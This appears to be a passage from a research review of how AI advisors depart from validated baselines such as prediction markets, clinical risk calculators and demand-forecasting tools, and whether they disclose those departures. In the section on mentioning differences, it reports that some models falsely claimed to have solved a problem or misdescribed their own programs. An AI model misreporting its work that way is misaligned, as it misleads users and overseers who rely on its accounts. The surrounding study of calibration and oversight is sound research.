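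*AIA Forecaster* has a more favorable result for a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and AI. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But the best blend of the two gave the system 33% of the weight (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The weight that minimizes the Brier score is the departure slope, so the slope here was about a third. The system's departures from the market price added useful information, but replacing the market price with the system's answer would have reduced accuracy.

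One likely reason for the large gap between the two results is how the systems gathered evidence. More capable newer models can't explain it, since the older system did better. Bridgewater's system let each agent choose its own searches and follow up on what it found, while the models in *ForecastGym* could only read what someone else's queries had returned. Bridgewater's system then combined ten separate runs, had a supervising agent search again where the runs disagreed, and pushed the final probability away from 50% to correct for excessive caution.

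That difference matters because the models in *ForecastGym* lost mostly by missing facts. For forecasts that were much worse than the market's, Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash look for the fact that would have helped. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the models never saw as to information they misread. Gemini knew the outcomes when it assigned these causes, so the ratio is at best a rough guide. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market put the probability of more than 50,000 near 100%. The album sold 61,000. The models also made plain reasoning errors. One question required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and all four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of them still gave it a probability between 43% and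 60%, while the market gave it 6%.

Averaging several runs probably helped too. On another set of questions, Alur and colleagues found that the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.118 for a single run. Random error also weakened the hiring managers' judgments. An AI advisor that answers only once, as most do in conversation, passes all of its random error on to the user.

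Another possible explanation is that the Bridgewater system saw some of the answers. Its questions had already resolved, and date filters on search engines are unreliable. Tao and colleagues reran searches for 60 settled questions with filters meant to hide anything published later. Results from one service all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions, and Gemini's Brier score improved to 0.080, from 0.224 with the results saved at the time. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained leaks. When they replaced the forecasts on suspicious questions with 50%, the overall score got worse by less than 1%. But they ran that check on a different set of questions, so it is only indirect evidence that leaks don't explain the slope of a third. They also tested the system on markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that closed within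 days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested another possible explanation for the models' lower accuracy, that the market has later news. He gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, questions from the play-money market Manifold and did not let them search. The models remained substantially less accurate than the market even when he used its price on the date their training data ended.

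### When the model sees the price

Forecasters who know the baseline's answer may depart from it more wisely, or may just stay closer to it. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 models the latest market price along with news reports and scored them on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error. Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.189 and 0.197, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.219. These models are more than a year older than those of late 2026.

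GPT-5's near tie implies a slope of about one half, so its overrides were informative. Some of that information may simply have corrected the market's calibration, which was worse than GPT-5's on these events. Several models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market absorbed late news faster and was ahead by the end. *TimeSeek* (2026) suggests letting the weight on the model depend on how much time is left and how uncertain the market is. It does not test such a blend, but a single slope for all departures would miss the pattern that Yang and colleagues found.

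Showing the market price also helped Gemini 3.8 Flash in *ForecastGym*. The model kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's, so its overrides still had a slope below one half. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied a narrower set of questions, about whether certain words would come up on companies' earnings calls. It found that combining a model's forecast with the market's gave better predictions than the market price alone, and that models were better calibrated when the prompt told them to treat the price as a baseline to evaluate.

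### Where AI beat the market or the base rate

The Bridgewater system clearly beat the market on 76 questions from public prediction markets included in *ForecastBench*, a widely used test of forecasting. The market price scored 0.097 (lower is better), while the system scored 0.085 without seeing the price and 0.075 after seeing it. A panel of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) scored 0.074. The best blend of the system's forecast and the market price gave the system 87% of the weight and didn't improve on the system alone, so a listener would have done well to follow the AI's overrides in full on these questions.

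With 76 questions, the confidence interval for that weight runs from 42% to 100%, so the true weight could be below 50%. The market was probably also a weaker baseline than the heavily traded ones, since the superforecasters beat it too. But weak baselines are common, and an AI advisor's departures from an outdated calculator may resemble this case more than the others.

| Test | Brier score of the AI | Brier score of the market | Departure slope |
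|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, last forecast | 0.219 | 0.176 | −0.13 (our calculation) |
| Tao and colleagues, all forecasts | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.02 (our calculation) |
| Alur and colleagues, heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| Alur and colleagues, *ForecastBench* markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 |

A base rate is an even weaker baseline. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models Polymarket questions with no other information and no way to search. The baseline forecast for every question was the share of all the questions that resolved "yes", which scored about 0.216. Four Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033. The larger of two Qwen models was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, was worse by 0.018.

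The study treats events after June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but its table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data as running to January 2026, so that model may have remembered some outcomes. Claude Opus 4.1 is a better test because its training data ends in March 2025, and it had the largest advantage, 0.033. A capable model can therefore probably improve on a crude base rate even without search, since the base rate ignores what the question is about. Li and colleagues also found that newer and more expensive Claude versions did no better than the others, which is a reason not to assume that the newer models of late 2026 have a much higher slope without search.

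### Risk scores and medical records

There is no market price for a patient's prognosis, so the medical studies compare language models with statistical tools. These studies mostly report how the model and the tool each performed alone. Those results can show which answer a patient should prefer, but not how much weight the model's answer should get when the two are combined.

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with random survival forests at predicting how long people with cancer would live. Random survival forests combine many decision trees fitted to the records of earlier patients, and they served as the baselines. The language model was GPT-5.6-Sol, one generation behind OpenAI's latest in late 2026, and it was given short written descriptions based on patients' records. The study covered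 five types of cancer in two groups of patients, one from a public dataset and one from the Providence hospital network.

GPT-5.6-Sol was nearly as accurate as the forest at predicting how many years a patient had left, and sometimes more accurate. For prostate cancer in the public dataset, its average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for the forest. Its error was also smaller for breast cancer at Providence, but more than half of those patients were still alive after 20 years, so the true size of the errors is unknown. Elsewhere, the forest was usually slightly more accurate. For lung cancer in the public dataset, for example, its error was 2.2 years, compared with 2.4 for the model.

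The forest was better at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups, as measured by the concordance index, which is much like an AUC for survival times. For the same prostate patients whose years of survival GPT-5.6-Sol had predicted better, the index was 0.75 for the model and 0.82 for the forest. The model could estimate roughly how long people with prostate cancer live, but it was worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. An advisor needs to make that distinction when an individual patient asks about a departure from the usual prognosis.

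The researchers fitted a separate one of these forests to each cancer and each dataset, an advantage that a published calculator lacks. GPT-5.6-Sol might have done better against an older tool from another country. For evidence closer to the heart case, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 ranked people by ten-year cardiovascular risk about as well as existing clinical scores did, and further work that found its probabilities poorly calibrated. GPT-4 is several generations old, but a model that ranks well and is poorly calibrated could rank the user correctly relative to other people and still estimate their risk at 15% when it should be 6%.

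In intensive care, a specialized neural network predicted outcomes better than doctors or the general language models tested. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, trained the network on the records of some 27,000 patients to predict 33 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. The paper appeared in January 2026, so it could not include the leading models of late 2026. Seeing the network's output improved doctors' scores on the Youden index by an average of 12% and language models' scores by 16%. The index is the share of sick patients correctly identified plus the share of healthy patients correctly identified, minus one. The gains compare doctors and language models with their own unaided predictions, so they don't show whether changing the network's predictions made those predictions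 more accurate.

An AI system can be much less accurate than a specialized statistical model. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with GRU-D, a neural network designed for medical measurements taken at irregular times. GPT-5.1 trailed by 7 points on one benchmark and by 47 on another, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to the AUC but better suited to rare outcomes. GRU-D was developed on the same hospital data that the researchers used for the test, which favors it.

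The same study has one of the clearest wins for a language model. After the researchers trained a model specifically to predict these outcomes and explain its reasoning, it averaged 57.4 points over five benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for GRU-D. It ranked first on four benchmarks and second on the other, and had the lowest Brier score in the comparison on all five. The lead in ranking was small. The model had also learned from thousands of patients with known outcomes, which makes it in effect a new risk tool that someone could validate and use as a baseline, so its success doesn't mean that a general chatbot can depart from GRU-D and be right.

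Newer methods aren't automatically better than older formulas, even at the calculator's own task of predicting risk from tables of data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested neural networks that were built to predict from tables and trained in advance on many simulated ones. These networks are not language models. In a simulation where the researchers knew every patient's true risk, the networks needed as much data as a standard regression formula to produce calibrated risks, except in the smallest samples.

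### Changing an estimate as a patient's condition changes

An advisor also has to revise its answer when new facts arrive, and a study of intensive-care patients suggests that some models do this badly. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) followed 2,000 patients, half of whom eventually needed a ventilator. At several points, a model estimated each patient's chance of needing one within 24 hours, once from the patient's current state alone and once when also given its own previous estimate.

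Showing the model the earlier estimate made its new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the patient's facts the same and raised only the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, which raised the new estimate by 26 points. Strong signs of worsening raised the model's estimate by 45 points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26.

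This is weak evidence about departures from a validated tool, because the earlier number was the model's own estimate and was often poor. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the other seven had at most 32 billion parameters, so all were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Qwen3-8B was barely better than guessing at ranking these patients (AUC 0.545), and its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, so almost any baseline would have been an improvement.

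Telling the model to look at the evidence first, or not to rely on its earlier answer, did not solve the problem. Zeng and Zhang had more success when they accepted a revision only if the patient's breathing measurements had changed in a way that supported it. This left fewer but more reliable revisions. Checking against measurements is also relevant more widely. It is stricter than the written justification that officers gave for overriding the PCRA, because a persuasive explanation alone can't pass it.

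### Adjusting a statistical forecast

Companies have long let planners adjust a computer's forecast of sales or demand, and researchers now give this job to language models. The model is given the tool's forecast and changes it, so these adjustments are true overrides. The departure slope also applies here, because its derivation doesn't require y to be 0 or 1. If the adjustments reduce the mean squared error, the slope is above one half.

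Some of the clearest evidence in favor of AI overrides comes from *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026). In that study, GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, adjusted forecasts from Chronos-2, a statistical model that extends a series of numbers from its own past. GPT-5 mini received information that Chronos-2 did not, such as expected electricity demand, the weather or a shop's promotions. With the full system, the adjustments reduced squared error by 6% to 29% on all seven datasets, which covered electricity prices in five markets, electricity use and retail sales.

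The full system included a form of practice with feedback. After each training period, it compared several ways GPT-5 mini could have judged the extra facts, picked the one that would have fitted best, and stored it for later use if it beat the unadjusted forecast. Without any such memory, GPT-5 mini still reduced the error on six datasets, by 2% to 20%, but increased it by 8% for electricity use. A simpler memory, which kept the model's original decision whenever it beat Chronos-2, was sometimes harmful. For retail sales, it made the error 59% larger than with no adjustment. Kwon and colleagues varied the feedback, which the studies of human overrides never did. They found that working out afterward how the facts should have been judged helped, but that remembering which decisions had succeeded was not enough.

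Some of these gains came more from facts Chronos-2 lacked than from the language model's judgment. Chronos-2 can use these facts directly, and the researchers tested this on two of the electricity markets. In the Nordic market, its squared error was 25.1 without the facts, 19.7 after GPT-5 mini's adjustments and 15.9 when Chronos-2 had the facts itself. In Germany, the three figures were 224, 159 and 73. If a tool can take a fact into account, it is often better to enter the fact than to let an advisor adjust the result. For example, if a user mentions their father's heart attack, an AI advisor would do better to enter it into QRISK3 than to adjust the risk score itself.

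On three other tasks, however, which the researchers chose because the extra facts did not help Chronos-2, adding those facts increased its error by 5% to 14%, while GPT-5 mini used them to reduce the error by 3% to 7%. GPT-5 mini was also less sensitive to faulty data. When the researchers shifted one of the Nordic or German inputs by 12 hours, Chronos-2 lost most or all of the benefit of the extra facts, and GPT-5 mini's adjustments became the better choice.

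The largest improvement comes from a case that resembles the broken-leg case. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. A statistical model called TimesFM predicted sales for the 2026 Spring Festival as if the days were mostly ordinary. A language-model agent looked up the holiday, found how far sales had fallen during the previous year's festival, and replaced the forecast with figures based on that drop. The average error during the holiday fell by 88%. It was also 80% lower than the error of Prophet, an older statistical tool that did have the holiday calendar.

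The evidence covers one route over a few holidays, and the researchers work for the travel company Trip.com. An annual festival is also easier to build into a formula than a professor's broken leg. The agent was instructed to give evidence for every change and to make none if the forecast already allowed for the event. In a longer test of 126 days, it changed the forecast only around four holidays, and it beat both TimesFM and Prophet on all four. We calculate from the published averages that its error on the other days was about 205 tickets (in the study's rescaled units), compared with 204 for TimesFM and about 153 for Prophet. The agent's whole advantage over TimesFM came from about 20 days on which it could point to something that TimesFM had missed.

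## Whether a model can tell that it has departed

The agent that adjusted the airline forecast started from the tool's number, so it always had a baseline to compare its answer with. An AI advisor in a conversation about heart disease may have only the user's description. To report that its 15% departs from QRISK3's 6%, it has to recognize that a calculator exists for this question, check that the calculator fits this user, obtain the calculator's answer, compare the two numbers and mention the difference. If it fails at any step, the user isn't told about the departure. An advisor that got each of the five steps right nine times in ten, independently of the others, would report only 59% of its departures (0.9 to the fifth power).

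### Recognizing that a baseline exists

The largest test of recognition is *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to write a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, and gave two tasks to eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. In the first, the conversation contained the recommendation, and the model had to spot it and name the guideline it came from. In the second, the model had to continue the conversation, and another language model judged whether its advice followed the recommendation.

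| Model | Spotted the recommendation | Named the right guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% |
| Range for all eight | 71–90% | 4–30% | 22–63% |

GPT-5 recognized 79% of the recommendations but followed only 63%, so it failed to give at least 16% of them even though it could recognize them when someone else gave them. For Llama 3 8B, the figure is at least 58%. These models had often learned what the guideline recommends but did not use it in their answers. An advisor that doesn't recall a guideline while answering cannot report departing from it. Even one that does recall it may be unable to name it, which leaves the user with nothing to look up.

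Not every failure to follow a recommendation is a departure that a user would care about. Some answers may have left something out, and a model that followed American advice on statins could fail a test based on the NICE guideline. All eight models are more than a year old. GPT-5 was the best at following recommendations and naming guidelines, so newer models may well do better.

Models have similar trouble with calculators. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 118 clinical tasks, worded as loosely as a busy doctor might word them. A task might ask how much danger a patient with chest pain is in without mentioning the HEART score that doctors use to answer this. The models could query a patient database, search the web and run calculations in Python. Even strong models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, had difficulty choosing all the calculators a task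 required, and they showed a "marked reluctance" to use the tools for arithmetic. Access to a calculator therefore doesn't ensure that a model will use it well, though training can help. A model that Zhu and colleagues trained to plan its work and use tools more readily did better than any other open-source model.

### Getting the calculator's answer

Once an advisor has thought of a calculator, it has to check that the calculator applies to the user and use the current version. If it ran QRISK3 for a user with type 1 diabetes, it would report a departure from a number that is not a baseline for that user. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that models sometimes recalled a different version of a formula from the one the test expected, such as the 2009 equation for kidney function instead of the 2021 one. An advisor that makes this mistake may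 report a departure that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

Models are unreliable at reproducing a calculator from memory. Krohn-Grimberghe tested two mid-range models on a benchmark of 55 medical calculators, in which the model reads a patient's notes and works out the score. GLM-4.7 was right in 36% of cases and GLM-4.6V in 52%. Including the formula in the prompt raised these figures to 85.5% and 81.5%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong under its best prompt. This suggests that GPT-5.2 could reach about 95% overall, assuming it would also solve the cases that GLM-4.6V got right. The biggest obstacle was therefore remembering the formula, which a developer can supply. The remaining errors come mostly from arithmetic, which software can do, and from picking the wrong facts out of the notes, such as a blood test from an earlier hospital stay.

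Missing facts are a harder problem, because users rarely mention everything a calculator needs. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) tests this with scores such as CHADS2, which doctors use to assess stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Two points or more mean high risk, so a patient with high blood pressure and diabetes is at high risk whatever else is true. But if a patient's only known risk factor is high blood pressure, and only their stroke history is missing, the score could be one or three, and the right answer is that the risk level can't be determined.

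When the eight models had all the facts, they were right at least 93% of the time. When missing facts could change the result, they recognized this in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. Each model's test included only scores that it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules did not cause these failures. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step raised its rate from 11% to 57%. But with that prompt, 102 of the 125 errors across all models still came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact and treating it as known.

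In the heart case, this habit could hide a departure. If the advisor already thinks the user is unhealthy, it may assume high cholesterol and a family history of heart disease, arrive at a "QRISK3 score" of 14%, and conclude that its own estimate of 15% agrees with the calculator. Asking the advisor to check its answer may not help. Watanabe and colleagues showed models their own answers in a new session and asked whether the answers were correct, but keeping only those a model approved did not make it better at recognizing when it couldn't tell. A prompt that encouraged caution helped in those cases, but it also made some models refuse to answer when the known facts were sufficient.

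### Comparing the two answers

The comparison also requires two answers of the same kind. An advisor that calls a user's risk "high" has not necessarily departed from the calculator's 6%. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a low probability can count as "high" risk if failing to treat the patient would be terrible. "High" may therefore express a value judgment, like the surgeons' 10% threshold for the advanced operation, and no one can tell whether it conflicts with the 6% until the advisor gives a number.

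That number may not be stable. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk of hospitalization for 50 invented psychiatric patients, then added irrelevant details, such as the patient's eye color or whether they like chocolate. GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from the originals as they added more of these details, with all four prompts they tried. The effect was less consistent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, and mostly not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an advisor's estimate moves in this way, it could depart from the calculator in one conversation and agree with it in the next, even though the user's health hasn't changed.

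A better-known worry is that models ignore base rates. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. People often give a much higher figure. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 made this mistake about as often as people do.

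Newer models have mostly overcome base-rate neglect, at least when someone tells them the base rate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave base-rate problems to six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their direct answers were so close to correct that the planned tests of base-rate neglect had nothing to detect. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that nine of ten configurations, when given the starting probability in a task about drawing chips from urns, combined it correctly with the evidence.

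Models still make large errors if they answer without reasoning first. When Jhang put the same sort of numbers into short stories, four models with reasoning off missed the correct probability by an average of 11 to 26 percentage points. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-120b missed by less than a tenth of a point. Three of the four were small or older models, but the fourth, Nemotron 3.5 Super, has 120 billion parameters and missed by 24 points. Most answers had to be on odd scales such as 0 to 13, which may have made the task harder. In a later experiment with three of these models and one other, asking for the arithmetic step by step reduced the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8, while asking for several estimates with weights increased it to 10.5.

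But a user who asks about their heart doesn't supply the base rate, so the advisor has to find it or rely on what it learned in training. *MoBayes* (2026) compared a language model acting as a doctor with a system that uses the model only for conversation and calculates the probabilities in a separate program. That system was about equally accurate for common and rare diseases, while the language model did much worse on rare ones. The paper attributes this to how often medical texts mention each disease. A model like this is using a distorted base rate rather than ignoring it, and doing the arithmetic correctly won't reveal the distortion.

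### What happens when the model consults a tool

A model that can see the tool's answer may instead defer to it too readily. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave language-model agents a neural network that predicts a scientific paper's subject from its citation links. The agents could accept the network's prediction or use their own judgment. Agents built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6 to 99.2% of the time. Their answers matched what the same model said without the tool only 17 to 37% of the time, so they were copying the tool, not agreeing with it independently.

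The tool also offered a second score that indicated where its prediction was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made only one call, read the prediction and stopped. For papers whose linked papers were mostly on the same subject, the network was right 71% of the time, while a different agent that could look up the linked papers' subjects was right 81% of the time. More capable models copied the network more often, with average agreement rising from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the smallest model departed from the network, it usually lost accuracy.

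This suggests that silent departures arise mostly when the model never consults the tool, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that models tend not to use tools for calculation. If this explanation is right, most silent departures are not overrides, and a rule that covered only overrides would miss them.

The evidence is thin, though. All of Wang and Vemuri's models were small and, by late 2026, old, and the prompt told them to consult the tool. The tool's output was also one of 40 subjects, which leaves less room for adjustment than a probability does. In Tao and colleagues' forecasting test, the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the market price and still kept about half the gap between its forecast and that price. Showing a current model the baseline may therefore shrink its departures without eliminating them. To settle the question, researchers would have to count silent departures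 with and without a tool call.

### Mentioning the difference

A model can notice a problem with its answer and still not tell the user. Zhang and Coston (2026) come close to testing this in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* They asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk from past records, for example to help child-welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. Some children in such records were safe because their families were investigated and given support, so a program that learns from all the records will underestimate the danger to similar children if nobody steps in.

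One solution is to learn only from the cases where nobody stepped in. This works if those cases are comparable to the rest after accounting for the recorded facts. The user needs to know about this assumption because it may be false. When told to use this solution, the six models tested in August 2026 named an assumption of this kind in only 2.4% of the responses that applied the solution correctly. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 21.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of its 30 responses about child welfare, so a current model can do this consistently on at least one task.

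When given no hint about the trap, the newer models often mentioned the problem but wrote the faulty program anyway. They did this in 86 of 150 responses about child welfare and 60 of 150 about healthcare. Of these, 63 child-welfare responses but only 25 healthcare responses included an explicit warning that the program did not predict what would happen without intervention. A doctor who received one of the 35 healthcare responses without this warning, or who skipped the explanation, would probably use the predictions for the wrong purpose.

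Encouragingly, the newer models in the same study wrote a sound program in 448 of 450 responses when the prompt described how past decisions had affected the outcomes but didn't name the correct method. With this and similar descriptions, the older models falsely claimed to have solved the problem, or misdescribed their program, in 8.1% of responses, compared with 0.15% for the newer ones. Leaving out an assumption is different from leaving out a calculator's 6%, but if models behave similarly in both situations, a developer could make many more departures visible by telling the model what to look for.

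### Why stated confidence is a weak substitute

Telling the user how sure the advisor is would be simpler than comparing its answer with the baseline, but it wouldn't reliably reveal a departure. An advisor can be very sure of an answer that departs from the baseline, and low confidence can be a false alarm when the answer matches. A user who is told "I'm 80% sure that your risk is about 15%" doesn't learn that a validated calculator gives 6%.

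The reliability of the stated confidence also depends on the model. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and computed a Brier score from each model's stated chance of being right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. A model that guessed at random and said so would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones, which scored 0.367. The questions were unusually difficult, since a quarter of them asked about things a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. But an advisor that has not seen a patient's test results is in much the same position.

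*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared models' stated confidence with a statistical baseline, the official American life tables. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 predicted a person's age at death from their sex and current age. They also gave the probability that each prediction was within a set margin of the true age. For a margin of one year, they gave 34% on average, while the tables implied about 10%. Across the whole test, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for chat models. Still, the researchers could detect the overconfidence only because they had the tables, and an advisor with the tables could have used them to make the prediction.

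Confidence might still be useful if it showed which advisor to believe when one departs from the baseline and the other does not. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found little sign of this. They asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions, then tested the models on those questions. The models broadly agreed about which factual questions looked hard. But when one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not, the confident one was barely more likely to do better, after the researchers adjusted for overall ability. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

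Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked about their ability to solve it. This means the test doesn't measure self-knowledge, but the behavior is sensible for an advisor, which could similarly run the calculator when asked about heart risk.

Recent models can also misjudge their own accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages and sexes. In five of the six, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported only 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and reported 88%. Three texts are far too few to estimate how common the problem is, and guessing a writer's age is very different from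 making a medical judgment.

There may be a better signal inside the models. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of three families of small open models. In one family, a simple formula applied to that activity tracked how often the model got a question right, with a correlation of 0.80, while the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to this signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method needs access to a model's internals, so a developer could use it but a user could not. It would still measure how likely the answer is to be right, not whether it departs from a baseline.

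### How many flags would be right

Suppose a detector flags answers that depart from a statistical baseline. It flags 90% of departures (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of the other answers (its specificity). If 5% of answers are departures, then out of every 1,000 answers the detector flags 45 of the 50 departures and 95 of the 950 others. Of its 140 flags, 45 are correct, or about 32%.

As with the disease test, the share of flags that are right depends on how common departures are. It is 8% if 1% of answers depart and 79% if 30% do. The share is lower for a detector of material departures than for one of departures of any size, because material departures are rarer. It may be higher for medical guidelines. GPT-5 failed to follow 37% of the recommendations in Tan and colleagues' test, and at that rate 84% of the detector's flags would be right.

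The best remedy for false flags is higher specificity. With departures at 5%, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only from 32% to 34%, while raising the specificity to 99% would increase that share to 83%. Even without these improvements, the detector would be of some use, because only 5 of the 860 unflagged answers would be departures. But users who find that two flags in three are wrong may start ignoring them.

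A model that reports its own departures is also a detector, and its sensitivity is probably below 90%. The model may have departed because it lacked information about the calculator or used a wrong assumption about the cholesterol level. The same missing information or wrong assumption would then affect its check for departures.

### Logging both answers

A program could make the comparison instead of the model. It could collect the facts from the conversation, run QRISK3 and store the calculator's 6% next to the advisor's 15%. The subtraction is exact, so errors would come only from the wrong choice of calculator, wrong inputs or a bug in the program.

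The program could also handle missing facts more safely than the models in Watanabe and colleagues' study did. If the user hasn't mentioned their cholesterol, it could run QRISK3 with the full range of realistic values. If the results ranged from 5% to 8%, the advisor's 15% would be a departure whatever the true value was. If they ranged from 5% to 18%, the program would have to report that it couldn't determine whether the advisor had departed, and ask the user for the missing result.

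Such programs do contain mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 in the calculators the benchmark used to mark answers. One misspelled "liver disease", so every patient with the condition lost the points for it. Another gave too few points at one boundary of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, the score from the study of patients with digestive bleeding. Such an error is dangerous because it affects everyone with the same characteristics, but for the same reason a test case can expose it and a single correction fixes it permanently. A model, by contrast, may get a formula wrong in one conversation and right in the next.

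If the advisor sees the program's 6% before answering, it may copy that figure, as Wang and Vemuri's agents did, and lose whatever it could have added. If the program runs only after the advisor has settled on an answer, the log contains two separate estimates. Once the outcomes are known, the operator can calculate the departure slope for this advisor and this calculator, much as Cohen and colleagues evaluated officers' overrides. Self-reports would omit any departures the model failed to detect, and those may well be the least accurate.

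A log doesn't show why the advisor departed, so the advisor still has to give its reason, such as an inherited disorder that the calculator leaves out. That reason needs checking too, because a model can explain its errors plausibly and still have poor judgment. After Lee revealed the right answers, one model blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models.

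Many baselines also aren't programs: a guideline is a text, and someone has to choose the reference class for a base rate. In these cases a second model could compare the answer with the baseline, as the judge did in Tan and colleagues' study. Its verdicts agreed with those of 56 clinicians at 0.62 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to measure how often a model departs from guidelines, but if real departures are rare, a judge with this error rate could wrongly flag many individual answers.

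## What expert witnesses must say when they depart from established methods

A court hearing an expert has much the same problem as a user asking an AI advisor about heart disease. Suppose the user sues over an injury, the compensation depends partly on their future health, and a cardiologist testifies that their ten-year risk is 15%. If QRISK3 gives 6%, the judge would want to know, but can't redo the cardiologist's analysis and may never have heard of QRISK3. Judges have been writing rules for this situation for decades, and these rules are the closest existing model for a duty to disclose departures from a validated baseline.

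### Civil cases in England and Wales

The modern English rules for expert witnesses go back to a 1993 judgment in an insurance dispute over a ship, the Ikarian Reefer, in which Mr Justice Cresswell listed seven duties. The Expert Witness Institute's *Ikarian Reefer* reproduces the list and describes the current court rules as following it. Experts must state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion, and must not omit material facts that could count against it. If they have too little data for a properly researched opinion, they must say that it is provisional. If they change their minds on an important point after the two sides have exchanged reports, they must tell the other side.

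None of the seven duties requires experts to report what others in their field think. The cardiologist could list every relevant fact about the patient without mentioning QRISK3, unless the judge counted the calculator's 6% as a material fact too.

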